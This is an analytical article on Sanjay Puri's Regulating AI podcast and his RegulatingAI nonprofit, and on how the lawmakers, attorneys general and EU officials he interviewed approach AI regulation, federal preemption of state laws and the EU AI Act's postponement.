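# Sanjay Puri's Regulating AI podcast and its interviews with lawmakers

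## From Indian-American lobbying to a podcast on AI regulation, 2002 to 2024

Sanjay Puri is an Indian-American businessman and political organiser in Washington who has hosted the Regulating AI podcast since 2023. The weekly interview show, subtitled "Innovate Responsibly", is about how governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Its guests have included members of the US Congress, a state governor, one of the lead architects of the European Union's AI Act and several former heads of government. Puri also runs a nonprofit initiative with almost the same name, RegulatingAI, which holds briefings for lawmakers and their staff, and he chairs Knowledge Networks, the Virginia organisation behind it. Before he took up AI regulation, he spent two decades raising money and lobbying for Indian-American causes.

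Most of the information about the podcast comes from Puri's own organisations: websites, show notes, an award entry, and press releases sent through EIN Presswire, a paid distribution service. Some of the news coverage is also based on those releases.

### Two decades of access to Congress

In September 2002 Puri and Vikram Chauhan founded the United States India Political Action Committee (USINPAC). A political action committee collects donations and passes them to candidates. In early 2003 USINPAC gave $50,000 to seven politicians, five of whom won their races, and by June 2006 it had given more than $200,000 to candidates for Congress. It supported both Democrats and Republicans and had long alliances with some, including Hillary Clinton. It also held receptions on Capitol Hill and briefed the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. In 2015 *The Economist* called it "the main political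 lobby for Indian-Americans in Washington".

USINPAC's best-known cause was the US-India civil nuclear agreement, which ended an American moratorium on selling nuclear fuel and reactor parts to India. President George W. Bush announced the agreement in March 2006, and Congress passed the Hyde Act that year and approved the agreement itself in 2008. USINPAC and two other Indian-American groups worked to win the votes of the India Caucus, which then had 39 senators and more than 180 members of the House. It is hard to say how much USINPAC contributed to the result, since the White House also wanted the agreement. But the campaign brought Puri into contact with the caucus, and by the time he took up AI, he knew how to get congressional staff to attend events. He testified before a House committee on relations with India in March 2013, and his media kit still lists testimony in Congress among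 his credentials.

Sanjay Puri also has a business interest in the technology. He founded and chairs AutoNebula, which he describes on his website as an investment firm for connected-transport start-ups that link the United States and India. In 2024 he said it had worked with around 25 companies and backs software for self-driving cars and commercial trucks. He therefore stands to gain or lose from government policy on autonomous vehicles, and he has publicly called for consistent rules on them.

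### The podcast and its nonprofit

In an interview with The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, Puri said he started the show because there was plenty of talk about innovation and machine learning but not much about policy and governance. He also wanted to hear from people other than the chief executives of large companies, who have a vested interest in the outcome.

The question of how to regulate AI without stifling innovation runs through the whole series. It appears in the publisher's description of Puri's *RegulatingAI Podcast* on Apple's platform and on his own site, where "killing" sometimes replaces "stifling". The wording presupposes that rules tend to hinder innovation, so a guest who disagrees has to challenge the question itself. Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, did so on the show. In the podcast's notes on the app Castbox, a chapter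 of his episode is titled "Why innovation and regulation are not a trade-off".

In most episodes Puri talks with a single guest, but some are panels or live recordings from conferences. The median length is 35 minutes. According to the page about *Regulating AI* on Puri's website, the guests were to include small businesses, community colleges, labour unions and other "stakeholders not previously at the table".

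Puri argued for that choice in *Redefining AI Regulation*, an essay from the show's early period. He complained that large corporations and elite universities dominate the debate, and that congressional hearings leave out small firms, manufacturers, health workers and community colleges. He noted that 33.2 million small companies make up 99.9% of American businesses and that community colleges teach about 41% of the country's undergraduates. The show has drifted some way from that plan. The titles of the twenty newest episodes in May 2026 name an ambassador, a former prime minister, officials of UN bodies and people from EY, ServiceNow and the University of Michigan, but no small business, community college or union. In the episode on small farmers, a member of the European Parliament speaks about them.

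The nonprofit RegulatingAI developed alongside the podcast. In a June 2024 press release, Regulating AI (2024) said it aimed to shape the future of AI legislation "through education and dialogue" and announced an advisory board with former Senator Cory Gardner, four former members of the House, a former president of Bolivia and a former prime minister of Finland. Three of the five former members of Congress are Republicans and two are Democrats, a mix similar to the one USINPAC had always cultivated.

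Accounts of the organisation's legal form vary. The American Bazaar's *RegulatingAI, founded by Indian American Sanjay Puri, hosts congressional briefing*, an article on its first big event, introduced it in spring 2024 as a newly established nonprofit. In the later interview, Puri called it a 501(c)(3), the US tax status of charitable and educational bodies, and mentioned no parent organisation. On November 8, 2024, RegulatingAI (2024) still called itself a "US based non-profit", but by January 25, 2025, RegulatingAI (2025) called itself a nonprofit initiative under Knowledge Networks. Knowledge Networks claims the 501(c)(3) status for itself on *Global AI Network*, a page recruiting advisers. In June 2026, Regulating AI (2026) used the name "Regulating AI Inc." while still calling itself an initiative of Knowledge Networks.

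The most likely explanation is that Puri set up RegulatingAI as a small nonprofit corporation and then, around the turn of 2025, put it under an umbrella organisation with his other projects. "Inc." suggests that the corporation still exists. Knowledge Networks, perhaps under an earlier name, may also have held the tax status all along, with Puri speaking loosely. His organisations are not careful with such labels. The June 2026 release, for example, calls him both "Founder and CEO" and "Founder and Chairman" of the same body. The Internal Revenue Service's register of exempt organisations would show which of the two is tax-exempt.

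The question matters because a 501(c)(3) may not support candidates, which is the purpose of a political action committee, and may lobby only to a limited extent. Puri told The American Bazaar that RegulatingAI does no lobbying and only educates decision-makers, through briefings, policy papers, events and webinars. He concentrates on congressional staff because he thinks it unrealistic to expect every lawmaker to become an AI expert. Chiefs of staff, legislative directors and committee staff attended the briefing on Capitol Hill on March 29, 2024, which had two panels with speakers from the United States, the EU, India and Africa.

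Whether that counts as lobbying depends on the definition. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation, and a panel on what Congress could learn from other countries probably doesn't qualify. The organisation's work is closer to lobbying in the everyday sense. The American Bazaar reported that it "urged the US Congress" at that briefing to address AI regulation, and the second panel's moderator had the title of Government Affairs Manager. RegulatingAI described its purpose as a platform for "grassroots advocacy" in its profile for Ai4, an industry conference. Puri said it would be a win to get certain issues onto the legislative table, so he is trying to set the agenda, even if he backs no particular bill.

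### How many people listen

An undated page on Sanjay Puri's site lists 41 episodes, 9,900 listeners and 26,400 downloads for his *RegulatingAI Podcast* (2023). In May 2026 the podcast directory Play Podcasts had 171 episodes of the show, of which 77 came out in 2025 and 26 in 2026. That leaves 68 for 2023 and 2024 together, so the count of 41 probably dates from 2024 at the latest. If the listener and download figures are equally old, the show was then averaging about 640 downloads per episode.

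The total of 171 is slightly too high because the organisation posts some interviews twice. For example, a 19-minute conversation with Raju Narisetti about the future of journalism appears in February 2026 and again in April, with the words of the title rearranged.

In its entry for the Shorty Awards, a prize for work on digital and social media, the organisation put downloads at over 29,000, with listeners in more than 30 countries, and said that its listenership had grown by 300% in a year. (The podcast became a finalist in the News and Politics category, as The American Bazaar reported.)

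There is little independent data on the size of the audience for Puri's podcast. When Castbox listed 147 episodes, it showed 14 subscribers and 124 plays, but most listeners presumably use other apps.

These figures don't measure whether the show reaches or influences lawmakers. A download means a device fetched a file, whether or not anyone played it. Nobody has published a count of the legislators or staff who listen, or evidence that an episode changed a bill. The organisation said in its award entry that invitations to hold congressional briefings had come "as a result of our Podcasts". That is plausible, but the podcast's effect would be hard to separate from that of the contacts Puri had built up since 2002. With an audience of this size, the guest list is probably better evidence of the show's standing than the downloads.

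### Puri's case for regulation

Puri explained his own views at some length in the interview quoted above. The American Bazaar's archive dates it to November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election that returned Donald Trump to office.

He began by saying that a cancer drug has to go through clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ensures that planes are safe. He said a technology as transformative as AI needs safeguards too.

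Drug approval is far stricter than anything Puri later asks for. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs permission to test it on people, usually runs three phases of trials, and submits the results to the FDA. The company bears the burden of proof throughout, and it cannot legally sell the drug until the agency approves it. The FAA certifies an airliner's design, the manufacturer's production system and each individual aircraft. If either system applied to AI, no company could release a new model until a federal agency had examined the evidence and approved it.

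Puri asked for a consistent set of rules that developers can follow "without halting progress", not an FDA for AI. In his earlier essay he had worried that even the EU AI Act, which lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance, would be too heavy a burden for organisations with few resources. Later that November, Intelligent CIO's *RegulatingAI geared for accelerated technological growth in a new Trump administration* reported that his organisation welcomed Trump's plan to reduce regulatory barriers, while still asking for a "balanced framework". That position is hard to reconcile with support for an FDA for AI.

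The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, had already brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss the same comparison. Its memo, *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. In the full report of August 2024, AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA is useful mainly for its lessons on regulating products before they reach the market while that market keeps changing, and much less so as a road map. A drug trial measures whether the drug works for its stated use and at what risk. One difficulty with applying this model to AI is that people use a general-purpose chatbot for nearly anything, so it is unclear what a trial would have to show.

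Perhaps Puri meant the comparison loosely, as a reminder that people accept safety rules in other industries, which still bring out new products. It works for that purpose, but it does not help anyone choose between strict rules and light ones.

He next argued that rules can help the companies that have to obey them, provided they are the same everywhere. He hoped for a global framework because he thought a fragmented one would stifle innovation. He gave the example of autonomous vehicles, where he said the obstacle is the patchwork of rules across states and countries, not the technology. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since complying with many different rulebooks raises legal costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. As an investor in self-driving trucks, he could also be expected to take this position. But a uniform rule can be strict or nearly empty, and companies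 that want as few duties as possible also ask for a single national standard.

Puri worried that a few large companies would come to control AI, as a few came to control social media, and that regulation would speed this up. Many big technology firms have called for rules, he noted, and some smaller ones suspect that the aim is to raise barriers against them. Requirements written to fit a large corporation's resources could keep everyone else out, much as long drug trials favour companies that can afford to wait. The first worry is a reason for a government to do more, while the second is a reason to be careful about doing anything.

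The standard solution is to scale the duties to the size of the company or the power of the model. The EU AI Act uses a version of this approach, placing extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a level that only well-funded developers reach. Puri said that lawmakers need to craft their frameworks carefully to avoid stifling smaller players, but he did not say whether or where he would set such a threshold.

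He was more specific about language. AI developers train their systems mostly on English text, so the systems may favour Western, English-speaking cultures and handle the history and customs of other places badly. Languages with little presence online could decline. This is a natural concern for someone who has spent his career between the United States and India, and it comes up often with the podcast's guests from the Global South. It is less clearly an argument for regulation. As a remedy, Puri mentioned that some countries are building their own language models, which takes public money and computing power more than rules.

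He thought Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI act, given the polarised politics and the fear of holding back American companies against countries that "might not share our values". He expected incremental laws on particular subjects such as deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio of real people. Members had introduced more than 100 bills on AI and passed none of them. The country had an executive order, a "Bill of Rights" (a White House document without legal force) and a safety institute at the federal standards agency. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, fits his forecast. But if Congress legislates one subject at a time, the states will fill the gaps, and developers will face the patchwork he warned about instead of the consistency he wanted.

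When the interviewer asked what success would look like, Puri named three issues he wanted lawmakers to take up: deepfakes, discrimination and bias in hiring. All three are already happening, and a legislature can address each with a fairly narrow statute. Loss of human control over AI systems does not come up in the interview, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When the interviewer asked whether lawmakers knew enough about AI's "potential dangers", Puri talked about the AI caucus, Senator Chuck Schumer's listening sessions and national security.

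The omission may explain why light rules seem enough to him. If hiring software turns out to be biased, a regulator can order an audit, a court can compensate the applicants and the company can fix the product. Someone who worries about a system that people can no longer correct or switch off will want it checked before release, a step Puri left out of his account of drug approval.

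## American lawmakers and state officials on the podcast, 2025 to 2026

According to its episode list, Puri's podcast hosted eleven members of the House of Representatives between March 2025 and January 2026. The five Democrats were Suzan DelBene, Ted Lieu (in a two-part interview), Gabe Amo, Jake Auchincloss and Sarah McBride. The six Republicans were David Schweikert, Mike Kennedy, Nick Begich, Kat Cammack, Ben Cline and Jay Obernolte.

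Puri had also interviewed at least two senators in September and October 2024, Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Both belonged to the bipartisan group that wrote the Senate's roadmap for AI policy. Young discussed the roadmap's $32 billion of public investment, competition with China and the importance of semiconductors, according to RegulatingAI Podcast's *Breaking Down the Senate AI Policy Roadmap with Senator Todd Young*. RegulatingAI Podcast's *Regulating AI Innovation for National Security and Healthcare with Mike Rounds* covers topics including intellectual property and national security. Both senators seem to have talked more about keeping the United States ahead than about restraining companies, although Young also discussed how existing laws apply to AI.

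Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat then in her last year in the House, saw legislation as more urgent. The notes for her January 2024 episode, *Balancing AI Risks and Promises with Congresswoman Anna Eshoo*, list the urgent need for lasting AI laws and her forecast of when Congress would act.

Congress has still not passed a general AI law, and the states have been writing their own. In May 2026 David Stauss said on Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's podcast, that roughly 500 AI-related bills had been introduced in state legislatures. Many of Puri's later interviews therefore turn to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Puri is not neutral on preemption and has complained about the patchwork of rules since 2024.

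### Lieu, McBride and Obernolte

Ted Lieu co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte. Lieu's office published an account of his interview, *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025), on April 7, 2025. Puri probably recorded the interview in 2024, because the account refers to that year's election as upcoming.

Lieu's most definite proposal was his Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, which would require a human decision before any nuclear launch. He argued that nobody really knows how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, arrive at their answers. They also "hallucinate", producing fluent statements that are false. He thought this made them far too uncertain for critical national security decisions.

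Lieu applied the same worry to medicine, saying that software that fills prescriptions has "got to be a thousand percent correct every time". No doctor or pharmacist meets that standard, and a regulator who applied it literally would reject software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Lieu also hopes that AI will make health care more efficient, so he would presumably accept some error rate, but he didn't name one or say which agency would check it.

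Lieu was vaguer on most other subjects. He expected disruption in the labour market but said new technology has usually created more jobs than it destroyed, citing the word processor, which reduced the number of secretaries but created other work. He supported open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, especially for academic and government research. He said someone will have to manage the risks of that access carefully as models become more capable. He didn't say when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, which is the hard question because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. He thought the best defence against deepfakes in elections was to tell people that they exist.

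Puri's 25-minute conversation with Sarah McBride, a first-term congresswoman from Delaware, came out on November 20, 2025. In the press release that followed, EIN Presswire's *Congresswoman Sarah McBride Joins Sanjay Puri to Talk Federal Regulation* (2025), she asks for a "Goldilocks solution", with rules strong enough to provide guardrails but not so strict that they make American companies less competitive. Nearly every guest could agree to that, as could Puri, but it doesn't specify how strict the rules should be.

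She wants the federal government to use its spending power to help small businesses adopt AI, because they often lack the capital to do so. She also wants full funding for the National Science Foundation and for NIST, the federal standards agency. She would not let an AI system make decisions alone in criminal justice, immigration or public benefits.

That last rule resembles Lieu's rule for nuclear weapons, but it is harder to apply. A launch decision is rare and would have the full attention of everyone involved. A caseworker who has to confirm hundreds of software recommendations a week may end up approving all of them, and the human check would then change very little.

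McBride was gloomier than Lieu about jobs. She said AI should complement workers but warned that it could displace white-collar staff and widen inequality. She wanted a serious discussion of a stronger safety net, portable benefits (which workers keep when they change employers) and a universal basic income. The release presents these as ideas to explore, and it isn't clear which she would vote for.

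On preemption, she argued that the federal government should lead because a patchwork of state rules hurts small businesses and new companies, but that states like Delaware should be able to act when federal action falls short. The difficulty is who decides when it has fallen short. Companies may still face fifty sets of rules if each state decides for itself, while states have little room to act if Congress decides.

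Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, probably has more influence over federal AI law than most of the other House guests, but his interview is the least informative of the three. He spoke with Puri for 12 minutes at an Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) event, and the recording came out on January 2, 2026. The podcast's notes list the topics as the future of AI regulation, the balance between innovation and responsibility, ASEAN's role, and the need for ethical, inclusive frameworks, but they don't include any of his answers.

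This was a missed opportunity, given the guest's background. Obernolte developed video games before he entered politics. Allen says in *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, an episode of a think-tank podcast, that Obernolte is the only current member of Congress with an advanced degree in AI. Obernolte also led the work on the House task force's December 2024 report. Allen asked him about the prospects for preemption, a subject absent from Puri's notes. Five months after the ASEAN episode, Obernolte published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws.

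### Governors and state legislators

State officials had been on the show well before preemption became the main dispute. In August 2024 Puri interviewed Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, and Monique Priestley, a member of the state's House of Representatives. They mostly discussed data privacy. RegulatingAI Podcast's *Protecting Consumer Rights in the Age of AI* covers "free" apps that collect users' data in exchange, a privacy bill with strict protections for children, and educating other legislators. They also discussed data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs.

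Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut appeared in 2025. He was already known for resisting AI regulation in his state, where a broad bill failed in 2024 after he threatened to veto it.

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, appeared on the podcast in October 2025 and was also more interested in adopting AI than in restricting it. His state had set up a sandbox, in which companies test AI products under supervision, and had arranged with OpenAI to certify workers' AI skills. Puri summarised Meyer's aim as being first to value and not "first to hype", with pilots and guardrails before the state uses a tool widely. A government can learn a good deal from a sandbox about how products behave, provided that somebody reports the failures as well as the successes. The partnership with OpenAI is more awkward, because Delaware may one day have to regulate the company that helps train its workforce.

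Scott Wiener, a Democrat in California's state senate, is the only state legislator in the episode list from February 2025 to June 2026, and the guest who has done most to turn concerns about advanced AI into law. Soumoshree Mukherjee, who wrote up the interview for The American Bazaar, traces Wiener's urgency to his family's flight from violence and to the AIDS crisis in San Francisco, when government inaction led to deaths. Wiener described attacks on the power grid, biological and chemical weapons, and mass cybercrime, dangers well beyond the deepfakes and biased hiring on Puri's own list of priorities.

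Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made companies liable for catastrophic failures. The industry fought it and the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, is much weaker. It requires the developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices, and it protects employees who report dangers. A company can comply with the disclosure rule by publishing a poor safety plan, but outsiders can criticise the plan, and employees who see the company ignoring it can come forward with less fear of losing their jobs.

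Wiener told Puri that a single federal law would be ideal. But he objected to preemption because California could give up its own rules for very little if the national law was weak, went unenforced, or changed with each election. He did want the federal government to take charge of unemployment caused by AI, since only it can tax and spend enough to reduce the harm.

According to Mukherjee, he said the United States has no deepfake regulations, which was an overstatement because Congress had passed the Take It Down Act that spring. The show notes for the episode, released on November 27, 2025, describe SB 53 as "now in effect," but it took effect on January 1, 2026. They also mention President Trump's "new AI executive order" on state laws, but he didn't sign it until December 11, after a draft had leaked in November. An executive order can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws in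 court, but it can't repeal them.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce existing laws, and the three who spoke to Puri in 2025 and 2026 said more about specific harms than most of the members of Congress he interviewed.

Mike Hilgers of Nebraska appeared in October 2025 to discuss AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which Nebraska had banned under LB 383. He also discussed why such crimes are harder to prosecute than traditional ones and the value of bipartisan coalitions. Banning these images has about as much support as anything in AI policy. The ban applies to something people do with AI, so it is compatible with almost any view of how Congress should treat the companies that build the models.

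Matthew Platkin had left office as New Jersey's attorney general by the time his interview appeared in May 2026, although EIN Presswire's *State vs Big Tech* (2026) still gives him the title. He argued that consumer protection law already forbids AI companies from misrepresenting the safety of products they know to be harmful, so states could pursue them without a new category of law. States used similar methods against tobacco and opioid companies. Without liability, he said, developers have too little reason to put safety ahead of speed and profit.

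When Puri asked his usual question about regulation and innovation, Platkin called the trade-off a false one promoted by industry. He mentioned seat belts and argued that strict oversight and a successful industry can go together, noting that the United States leads the world in developing drugs despite strict approval rules. Puri had used the drug comparison himself in 2024, but only to ask for safeguards in general.

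Platkin also wants Congress to reform or repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. That would matter a great deal for social media, but its effect on chatbots is less certain because the law may not cover answers generated by a company's own system.

The tobacco example also shows the weakness of relying on lawsuits. The states reached their main settlement with the cigarette companies in 1998, 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Liability works best when the harm builds up gradually and the company survives to pay for it. Platkin seemed to recognise that consumer law would not be enough, since he also suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

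Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, was most concerned about children. In EIN Presswire's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (2026), he said he thought chatbots could be worse than social media because they adapt quickly to one user's emotions and weaknesses, and so can reinforce a child's harmful thoughts in a way that a general feed does not. He cited cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged self-harm and violence. He rejected blanket restrictions and saw promise in AI tutors and even therapeutic chatbots. He wanted companies to have a duty of care towards children, with the state judging them by the results and leaving the design to them.

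Skrmetti also cited the RealPage case as an example of an old law applied to new software. Several states and the Justice Department alleged that landlords used a pricing algorithm to coordinate rents without speaking to one another. He thought the law should treat that like in-person collusion.

### The fight over state AI laws

Skrmetti had already helped defeat one federal attempt to stop the states, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations that the House included in its budget bill in May 2025. The press release credits him with leading a coalition of 40 attorneys general against it. Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), published by his own office at the time, is more modest, naming four leaders, including Clark of Vermont, and 36 other signatories. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99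 votes to 1. The letter presumably helped, but such a lopsided vote must have had other causes.

Supporters of preemption then tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill. In another letter, 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. They are probably the coalition that Platkin told Puri he had led.

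Skrmetti's argument against the ban was about timing. He accepts that the country needs a coherent federal framework, but until one exists the states are the main protection that consumers have, and a ban would leave nothing in their place. Platkin's objection would hold even after Congress had acted. He said that states are "laboratories of democracy", which can try out different rules and respond quickly, while federal institutions have been slow and technology companies lobby them heavily. (McBride used almost the same phrase for the European Union, whose rules she wants Congress to learn from selectively.)

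Among Puri's guests, McBride made the best argument for a national rule, which is that a patchwork of state rules harms small companies. That harm is real, but it doesn't justify the ten-year ban, which offered small companies relief from state rules but gave consumers no federal rule in exchange.

Obernolte attempted such an exchange in the draft he released on June 4, 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would impose audit, transparency and whistleblower-protection requirements on companies that train frontier models and have annual revenues above $500 million. In return, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, for example in hiring, housing and health care, and their general consumer and civil rights laws would stay in force.

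Trahan, who has not been among Puri's House guests in this period, defended the bargain to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only with the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without a meaningful standard amounts to a moratorium. She argued for uniformity because catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, originate in model development, where fifty different standards make little sense. If the bill passed in 2026, the preemption would expire in December 2029, which would force Congress to review it.

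Under this draft, Skrmetti and Platkin would keep most of the powers they defended on the show, and Nebraska's ban on abuse images would probably survive too. Wiener would lose more, because SB 53 regulates frontier model developers. In return, the draft requires independent audits, which are stronger on paper than the disclosure SB 53 relies on, but his worry about enforcement still applies. The federal centre responsible for AI standards would need its annual budget to rise from $15 million to $100 million, and Congress would have to appropriate that money separately.

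The line between developing a model and using it is also hard to draw. Hendrix asked whether a state could act against a companion app that harms children if the fault lay in the underlying model. Trahan said the bill should allow states to act, but admitted that the line is difficult to write into law. Skrmetti worries most about this kind of case, so the bill's final wording would matter a great deal.

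Lieu, Obernolte's former partner on the task force, and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Labour unions and consumer groups criticised the preemption clause, while two software and technology trade associations supported the bill. Two other Democrats and two Republicans in the House backed it, so the dispute does not closely follow party lines.

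Puri also interviewed Peter Goettler, who heads the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and doubts that government should regulate AI at all. The 42-minute episode of May 11, 2026 is titled "Can the Market Regulate AI Better Than the Government?" Puri's listing does not include Goettler's answer. The usual free-market argument is that a company with a harmful product loses customers, faces lawsuits and pays more for insurance, and that these pressures act faster than an agency can write rules. Advocates also argue that regulators know less about a new technology than its makers do, and that large companies can shape the rules to keep out competitors. Puri shares this last concern.

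This is fairly convincing for products that buyers can judge for themselves. It is much less convincing when the people harmed never chose the product, such as the tenants in the RealPage case or the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. It also leaves libertarians with a difficult choice on preemption. Fifty sets of rules burden business, but a single federal regulator would have more power than any state, and companies could not escape a bad rule by moving to another state.

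As of December 2026, Congress has not settled the question. On October 29, Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) described an "emerging patchwork" in the United States, with no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. State laws are still taking effect. In November, Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down* included a TechCrunch report that New York's AI safety law was coming into force and bringing new oversight of OpenAI and Anthropic.

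## European, Indian and Global South guests, 2025 to 2026

The EU AI Act, a general AI law passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including subliminal manipulation, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and some kinds of predictive policing. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, decides on loans or forms part of a medical device. Their makers must manage the risks, document how the system works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mainly require telling people that they are dealing with AI, and nearly all other systems face no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

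The fines also come in tiers. In a January 2026 social media post, RegulatingAI (2026) warned that they can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover "even for minor failures". This is misleading, because the top rate applies only to the banned practices. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%, and for small companies the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

### What Europeans told Puri about the Act

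Lucilla Sioli, who runs the European Commission's AI Office, spoke to Puri for 42 minutes in March 2025. According to the episode notes, RegulatingAI's *Balancing AI Governance & Innovation* (2025), she called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dilemma" and argued that rules create trust, which leads to wider adoption and more investment. In *What the EU AI Act Means for Global Businesses*, a podcast by the law firm Orrick, Christian Schröder admits that this "may sound a little bit counterintuitive". He explains that a high-risk system will carry a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, so buyers should accept it more readily.

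That is plausible for a hospital, which can't easily test diagnostic software itself. It is less convincing for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people started using before any of the Act's duties applied. Sioli also mentioned the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges that some American and Korean companies have signed. The pact is weak evidence that companies like the rules, since those that sell in Europe will have to comply anyway.

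The Commission has kept to this argument. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) reported in April that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, had defended the Act's "guardrails" as necessary for trust. Europe's pitch to investors is that its rules may be stricter than America's but are the same in every member state. Puri would presumably welcome that uniformity.

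Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP), led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act with one colleague. When he spoke to Puri in September 2025, he conceded more than Sioli had. RegulatingAI (2025) quoted him in a press release as saying "I'm happy as a European to be less competitive on something" if that protects certain values. This is hard to reconcile with a false dilemma, but it is probably easier to defend, because someone who admits that rules can reduce competitiveness can still argue that they are worth having.

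Benifei's main example was medicine. Mukherjee reported that Benifei asked whether anyone wants doctors to rely on untested AI systems for diagnosis and treatment. But EU medical device law already required evidence for such software, so the example shows little of what the AI Act adds. The Act's bans are a better example. Edward Santow, the former Australian commissioner, told Puri about an algorithm that Australia's largest police force used to profile Indigenous youth, and few people would call a ban on such profiling a loss to innovation.

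Benifei answered the complaint that the Act holds back European companies by saying that it applies to every developer who wants to sell in Europe. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an American start-up can grow at home first and deal with the Act later, while a European one faces it from its first customer. Benifei also pointed to sandboxes for start-ups, similar to Delaware's, and Puri's notes mention proportional fines.

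According to the same notes, Benifei discussed how to balance transparency with intellectual property, but the notes don't include his answer. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training data. Authors and publishers want the summary to be detailed enough that they can find their own work in it, but developers say that much detail would expose trade secrets.

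Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP who also worked on the Act, appeared in May 2025. RegulatingAI's *Inside the EU AI Act* lists his topics, including the effect on start-ups and liability for harm, but not his opinions. In February, the Commission had announced that it would withdraw a separate directive on AI liability, which Voss was steering through the Parliament.

Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor known for the term "Brussels effect", the EU's power to set rules that companies follow worldwide, made the most developed argument about innovation. She told Puri in New Delhi in February 2026 that regulation does not explain why Europe trails the United States in technology. The American Bazaar quotes her as saying "there is no digital single market in Europe". A company that wants to expand must deal with 27 jurisdictions, many languages and different tastes. RegulatingAI's press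 release on the interview (2026) adds the lack of a unified capital market, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent.

This is a good reason not to blame the AI Act for a gap that opened long before 2024, but the Act could still widen it. Bradford also sees differences in regulation among the 27 EU countries as part of the problem. If she is right, a single European law should help, for much the same reason that McBride wants a national standard in the United States.

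### The 2026 amendment

In July 2025 the Commission confirmed that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026 as planned, according to Skadden's *Tech Shifting Landscape* (2025), another law firm's podcast. Pressure for a delay was already building. Tech Policy Press described reports of a possible delay and cited industry lobbying, trouble finishing the technical standards, and objections from the US government as the causes. That August, law professor Raquel Brízida Castro discussed a two-year moratorium on the Act with Puri. By November, Skadden's *Apply AI* (2025) was citing former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's call for the Commission to simplify its digital rules so that they don't hold back innovation.

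The EU then agreed to postpone the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

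Benifei's worries have held up best. He told Puri that enforcing the bans would be one of the first challenges, and that the bodies applying the Act in each country needed "the right means to act". The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported that in February 2026 Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the Parliament's group monitoring enforcement, complained that a delay was undermining the AI Office's credibility and also raised the issue of its staffing. Benifei was also right that the Act would reach foreign developers. The Commission's new powers apply mainly to the makers of large models, most of them American, while a European bank with a high-risk lending system has until the end of 2027 to comply.

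Sioli's claim about trust matters most for high-risk systems, but it remains untested there because nobody has yet had to comply with the rules for such systems. The Act's critics won the postponement, but that doesn't prove them right about innovation, because late standards would have been a reason to wait even if the rules were sensible.

### Press releases and the articles that follow them

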